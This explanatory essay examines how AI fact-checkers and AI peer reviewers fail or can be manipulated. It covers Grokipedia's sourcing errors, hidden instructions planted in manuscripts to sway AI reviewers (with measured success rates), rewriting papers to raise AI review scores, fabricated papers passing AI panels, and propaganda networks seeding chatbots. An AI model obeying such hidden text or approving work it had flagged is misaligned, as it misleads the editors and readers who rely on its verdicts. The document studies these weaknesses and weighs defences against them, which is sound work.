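On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that uses Grok to write and check its articles, which often carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". Musk argues that a model can work through far more material than volunteers can. The team told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research their subjects across the internet, correct mistakes and add context. Musk predicted that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

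Tuquero (2025) reviewed articles on a range of subjects in Grokipedia, Musk's AI-powered encyclopedia, for PolitiFact shortly after the site opened with 885,279 articles. Many were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia, which Wikipedia's licence allows, but some copies left out the references. The article on "Monday" matched 96% of the text of Wikipedia's article but had none of its 22 references, so readers had fewer ways to check the same statements.

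In the text Grokipedia added, Tuquero found passages with no source, sources that didn't support the text, and misleading or opinionated claims. The article on the Canadian singer Feist stated that her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. The ranking didn't mention his death, because he was still alive when it was published. A fixed rule that compares dates would have caught this error without a language model. The article on Adele's song "Hello" relied partly on Instagram videos, which Wikipedia generally doesn't accept as sources.

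These examples show that "Fact-checked by Grok" doesn't guarantee even a basic source check. They don't establish how often Grokipedia is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often than Wikipedia. Walden and colleagues found that cited web pages failed to support about a quarter of the Wikipedia claims they tested. A fair comparison would take a random sample of passages that Grok had changed and have reviewers judge both versions without knowing which was which. Grok's versions could be more accurate on some subjects, since Wikipedia contains errors and contradictions that a machine could find.

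PolitiFact made a mistake of its own in this review by criticising Grokipedia for correctly stating that the physics prize traditionally comes first at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact removed the criticism in December and added a dated correction to the article.

At the time of the review, registered Grokipedia users could suggest edits, but nobody could see which edits the site had made, and it was unclear whether a person or Grok decided on them. Joseph Reagle, who studies online communities at Northeastern University, told PolitiFact that AI is useful when people can question it and push back. X users can reply publicly to Grok's verdicts, while Grokipedia shows readers only the finished article.

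## How a checker can be deceived or misused

Most of the errors described so far were accidental. Someone can also cause them deliberately by changing what a checker reads, or use an accurate checker to create a false impression.

### Hidden text in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some manuscripts on arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers in text that software could read but people could not see. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had reported. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers and found nothing. Eighteen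 is a minimum, because authors could hide text in the version they submit to a conference and remove it before posting the paper.

Some defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because every instruction favoured the author, while a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the paper. The machine-learning conference ICML did set a trap in 2026 by watermarking the PDFs it gave to reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap flagged about 1% of reviews as breaking a no-AI rule the reviewers had accepted. Reviewers at ICML are often authors too, and the conference rejected 497 submissions as a result of the flagged reviews.

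Two medical teams measured how well hidden text influences AI reviewers. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models on four versions of one urology paper, three of which had planted flaws. With neutral instructions, the models never recommended acceptance until the researchers added hidden praise, and then they almost always did. The hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that identified all the planted flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%.

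Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested four models on 180 heart and critical-care manuscripts. They recorded each model's recommendation, then hid text urging the opposite in the manuscript. In a third round, they warned the model to disregard any such text.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed despite the warning | Hidden text noticed after the warning |
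|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Models that noticed the hidden text could still follow it. But the overall figure of 84.4% comes mostly from tests in which the text pushed towards rejection, which no author would want. The models had accepted 643 of the 720 manuscripts they were first shown, so the text pushed towards acceptance in only 77 tests. The recommendation changed in 58 of those (75%), and in 31 (40%) after the warning. Some might have changed anyway, because the models accepted most manuscripts and the researchers never repeated a review without hidden text.

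Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist hidden text better. Lin found that hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism, but that trial was informal. Choi and colleagues repeated each condition 30 times and found that two of their three models still recommended acceptance every time when given strict instructions.

### Polished and fabricated papers

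Hidden text in a paper is easy to prove once someone finds it, and the conference ICLR now treats it as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Rewording a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer breaks no rule. In July 2026, the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reported that AI reviewers give uniform feedback and that tricks can raise the scores they give. These are also the two main findings of Baumann and colleagues.

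Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 random ICLR submissions, using an AI review of each one. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the new text. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the AI review score rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, at about 25 cents per paper. The rewrites mostly added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". More substantial changes were often interpretations that the results didn't support.

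A clearer paper might deserve a slightly higher score, and 0.45 points would change the outcome only for papers near the cut-off. The study also measured scores for whole papers. A checker that has to point to a specific wrong equation may be harder to influence through style, but the researchers did not test that.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place and three other OpenAI models review them. The researchers set the panel's cut-off so that it would accept about the same share of real submissions as ICLR had, roughly 32%. The panel then accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had tried to make them convincing. It most often accepted papers that exaggerated their improvements over earlier methods, and with a more lenient cut-off it accepted 82% of them.

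The AI reviewers sometimes flagged a problem but still approved the paper. The model that raised integrity concerns most often, o3, did so in 26% to 51% of the papers, but still gave accepting scores to between a quarter and a half of those. When the researchers used o3 only to detect fabrication, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also wrongly flagged 84% of the real ones. If one submission in 50 were fabricated, about 2% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated, which is hardly better than choosing papers at random.

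Jiang and colleagues did not give the same papers to human reviewers, who might have accepted many of them too. The models are also dated. But GPT-5 wrote these papers without seeing any reviews. A real fraudster could do better by repeatedly running a checker on a paper and fixing whatever it flagged.

Someone who invents a study can run a checker on it before submission and fix the contradictions it finds. If the study starts with ten contradictions and each run finds 60% of those that remain, an average of four are left after one round of fixes and fewer than one after three. The data are still false, but a journal that runs the same checker will probably find nothing. Honest authors use the same process to remove real mistakes. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that researchers already use AI tools to assess their own manuscripts. As this becomes normal,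 the absence of flags gives an editor less reason to trust a paper, and the editor has to ask for the data, code and logs.

### Feeding false claims to chatbots

A checker that searches the web also depends on what other people have put there. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

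Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

The two audits used different questions and different sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, while three of their own 13 questions concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. They took another five from NewsGuard's report almost seven weeks after it appeared, by which time chatbot companies could have reacted and other sites could have published corrections.

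They also object that NewsGuard didn't release its full list of prompts and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. The first objection is sound, because outsiders can't repeat the audit without the prompts. The second looks weaker, since NewsGuard's results have a separate category for answers that debunked the claim.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter these claims, because neither team sampled the questions people actually ask. The academic study's 416 answers are a smaller sample than they appear, because they cover only 13 questions and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdicts each time. A different set of 13 questions could have produced quite a different rate.

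Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have written little about, so a search finds mainly unreliable ones. None of the answers about widely debunked claims cited Pravda, and all 34 citations of it appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

This explains the citations well, but the false answers less well. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini never cited the network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Counting links can't show whether the network's articles influenced Gemini through its training data or its mistakes had another cause.

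The two explanations also overlap. Lawfare, a national security site, argues that propagandists exploit data voids by repeating a story across many fringe sites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) similarly describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russia, sees no contradiction between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network targeting gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps even if it doesn't target them.

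Which remedy would help depends on how false articles reach a chatbot. If they enter through training data, developers can remove them, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one open language model. This wouldn't stop the chatbot from finding the same articles in a live search. For that, it needs a list of sites to avoid or better reporting to find. Even a list may not be enough, because false claims can also reach a checker through sources it trusts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes.

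### Raters who work together

Community Notes have a different weakness, because their verdicts depend on who rates them. In October 2023, contributors told WIRED that groups were coordinating their ratings. The bridging algorithm makes it hard for a one-sided group to get a note published, but the group can more easily block one because many good notes only just qualify. Laprevotte's simulations of the main scoring model showed the same imbalance, though they don't measure how often real groups succeed.

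Notes from X's own AI writer may be even easier to suppress, because it can withdraw a note after only a few ratings. Nobody has published a test of how well it resists a coordinated group.

### An accurate checker with a chosen target

A person can also mislead the public with a checker that makes no mistakes, by choosing whom to check. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that checks become policy levers rather than neutral diagnostics once they are part of peer review. A public list of errors also acts as a policy lever.

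Suppose two groups of scientists disagree about a policy. Each has published 10,000 papers, 5% of which contain a serious error. An auditor who dislikes group A checks ten times as many of its papers as group B's, chosen at random within each group. The checker finds 80% of the errors in the papers it checks, and experts confirm every flag before it is published.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
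| Papers published | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers with a serious error | 500 | 500 |
| Papers checked | 5,000 | 500 |
| Faulty papers among those checked | 250 | 25 |
| Faulty papers found and listed | 200 | 20 |
| Listed per 100 papers checked | 4 | 4 |

The list contains 220 real errors, and group A made 91% of them. Readers will naturally conclude that group A is less careful, although the groups are equally careful. Human review can't prevent this misreading, because every entry is correct, but the auditor could prevent it by publishing the last row of the table.

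Even the number of errors found per 100 papers checked can mislead if the auditor picks papers that look suspicious. If the 5,000 papers checked from group A had included all 500 of its faulty ones, the checker would have found 400 of them, and the list would show eight errors per 100 papers checked for group A and four for group B.

Checking can be uneven even without a hostile auditor. Because people ask Grok about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', a bare count of its "false" verdicts would exaggerate any difference between the parties. Money could have the same effect if YesNoError's token holders chose which papers to scan. Using a checker to rank papers raises a related problem. Spichak reports that researchers were divided when the company QED Science used its AI tool to name the top 1% of preprints.

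In January 2024, the investor Bill Ackman announced a plan close to the example. After Business Insider reported plagiarism in the dissertation of his wife, the former MIT professor Neri Oxman, he said on X that he would review the work of MIT's whole faculty, its president and its board for plagiarism. He predicted that no body of academic writing could survive a search by AI. This was a plan rather than a published audit, and the prediction may be exaggerated. But if nearly everyone's work contains something to flag, as Bianchi and colleagues' audit of machine-learning papers suggests, who looks guilty depends largely on whose work is checked.

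Governments have also questioned selected journals. In September, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) drew attention to a US Justice Department official's queries to journals about "partisan" views. In April 2025, Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, wrote to several medical journals to ask how they handled misinformation and competing viewpoints. He did not list errors in their papers. There is no sign that AI was used in either case, but an official with a cheap checker could attach a list of real errors to such a letter.

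### When states do the checking

A state can also exploit the reputation of fact-checking. In 2025, Russian organisations including the state news agency TASS launched the Global Fact-Checking Network. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, which is based at the Poynter Institute in the United States and assesses its members against a code of principles. Another founder, ANO Dialog, was already under US sanctions for its part in Russian influence campaigns.

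The Global Fact-Checking Network can spread state messaging without AI, but it could also mislead AI checkers. Developers often tell a chatbot to consult professional fact-checkers, as He and colleagues did in their experiments. A chatbot that recognises fact-checkers by their names or article format could treat a state's denial as an independent finding.

A checker can be state-funded without being propaganda. SciFy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, builds AI tools to judge whether surprising scientific claims are feasible, such as a 2022 claim by Chinese researchers about breaking encryption with existing quantum computers. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* describes one team's tool, which splits a claim into parts and checks each against the literature or a simulation. For example, a claim about self-repairing armour fails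 if the armour has to stay solid in the tropics but its material would melt there.

DARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory are comparing the tools with human experts in three rounds, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. In the first round, the teams had 48 hours to assess the claims, and all met DARPA's goal of "moderate" agreement with the experts. Clayton Kerce, a member of one team, recalled that the experts changed their assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis, though DARPA had not yet released official numbers. The analysis may have shown the experts evidence they had missed, or it may have persuaded them of something false. We can tell which only when we learn whether each claim was true.

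SciFy is meant to keep the military from chasing imaginary threats or missing real ones, and nothing suggests that anyone has misused it. But according to Scientific American, its tools could also help decide which research the military funds. Scientists whose proposals were rejected would then want to know the tools' error rate and be able to respond to their assessments.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

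Random sampling directly addresses selective auditing. If the auditor in the example had checked 500 random papers from each group, the list would contain about 20 errors from each, and chance would rarely produce a gap between the groups of more than 2.4 errors per 100 papers. Researchers such as Gracia and Iversen and colleagues already sample this way, so the method is well established. No one appears to have tested it as a rule for people who publish accusations, and an auditor with a grudge has no reason to adopt it. Random sampling can show whether two groups differ, but it would miss most errors, so it can't replace a search for the worst papers.

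Publishing a checker's methods and error rates has a better practical record. Public code let Schmidt explain statcheck's false alarms, and it lets outsiders rerun the scoring of Community Notes even though one company runs the programme and competes in it. The principle is the title of trustworthy.scientific.claims' *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (2026). Baumann and colleagues want conferences to release the instructions and model versions they use, and to attack their own systems before relying on them. They cite false positive rates of up to 35% for current error-detection tools and consider this too high for the tools to influence reviewers, though authors might still use them on drafts. Openness also carries a risk, since a fraudster who knows which checker a journal uses can practise getting past it. No study has weighed that risk against the benefit.

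A right of reply would let authors answer a flag before the public sees it, as the German Psychological Society demanded in the statcheck dispute. Jiang and colleagues want authors whose papers are flagged to be presumed innocent and able to appeal. Wiki Education already gives contributors a similar chance when it removes suspected AI text. Nobody has run a trial comparing flags with and without a reply, so the effect of a reply on precision is unknown. A right of reply also wouldn't correct a selective list whose entries are all true.

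Researchers have tested using several checkers together more than the other proposals, with discouraging results. Hidden text influenced models from four companies, and a panel of three models accepted fabricated papers. In the rewriting study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Three chatbots may therefore share the same weakness. A better combination would include different kinds of check, such as a language model, a fixed rule and a person who looks at the data, but these studies did not test such a combination.

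To detect hidden text, Lin proposes a fixed rule comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. A person can then inspect any differences. This seems more promising than warning the model, which failed in most of Tomazini and colleagues' tests, but Lin did not measure how often the rule works.

Conferences have begun to test AI assistance in peer review before depending on it. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. Baumann and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment at NeurIPS that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot they can use freely, or with more structured AI help. Senior reviewers judge the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviews, and asks them how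 accurate the AI reviews are. The NeurIPS and EMNLP experiments measure how useful AI is when authors have agreed to take part, so they may tell us little about authors who try to deceive it.
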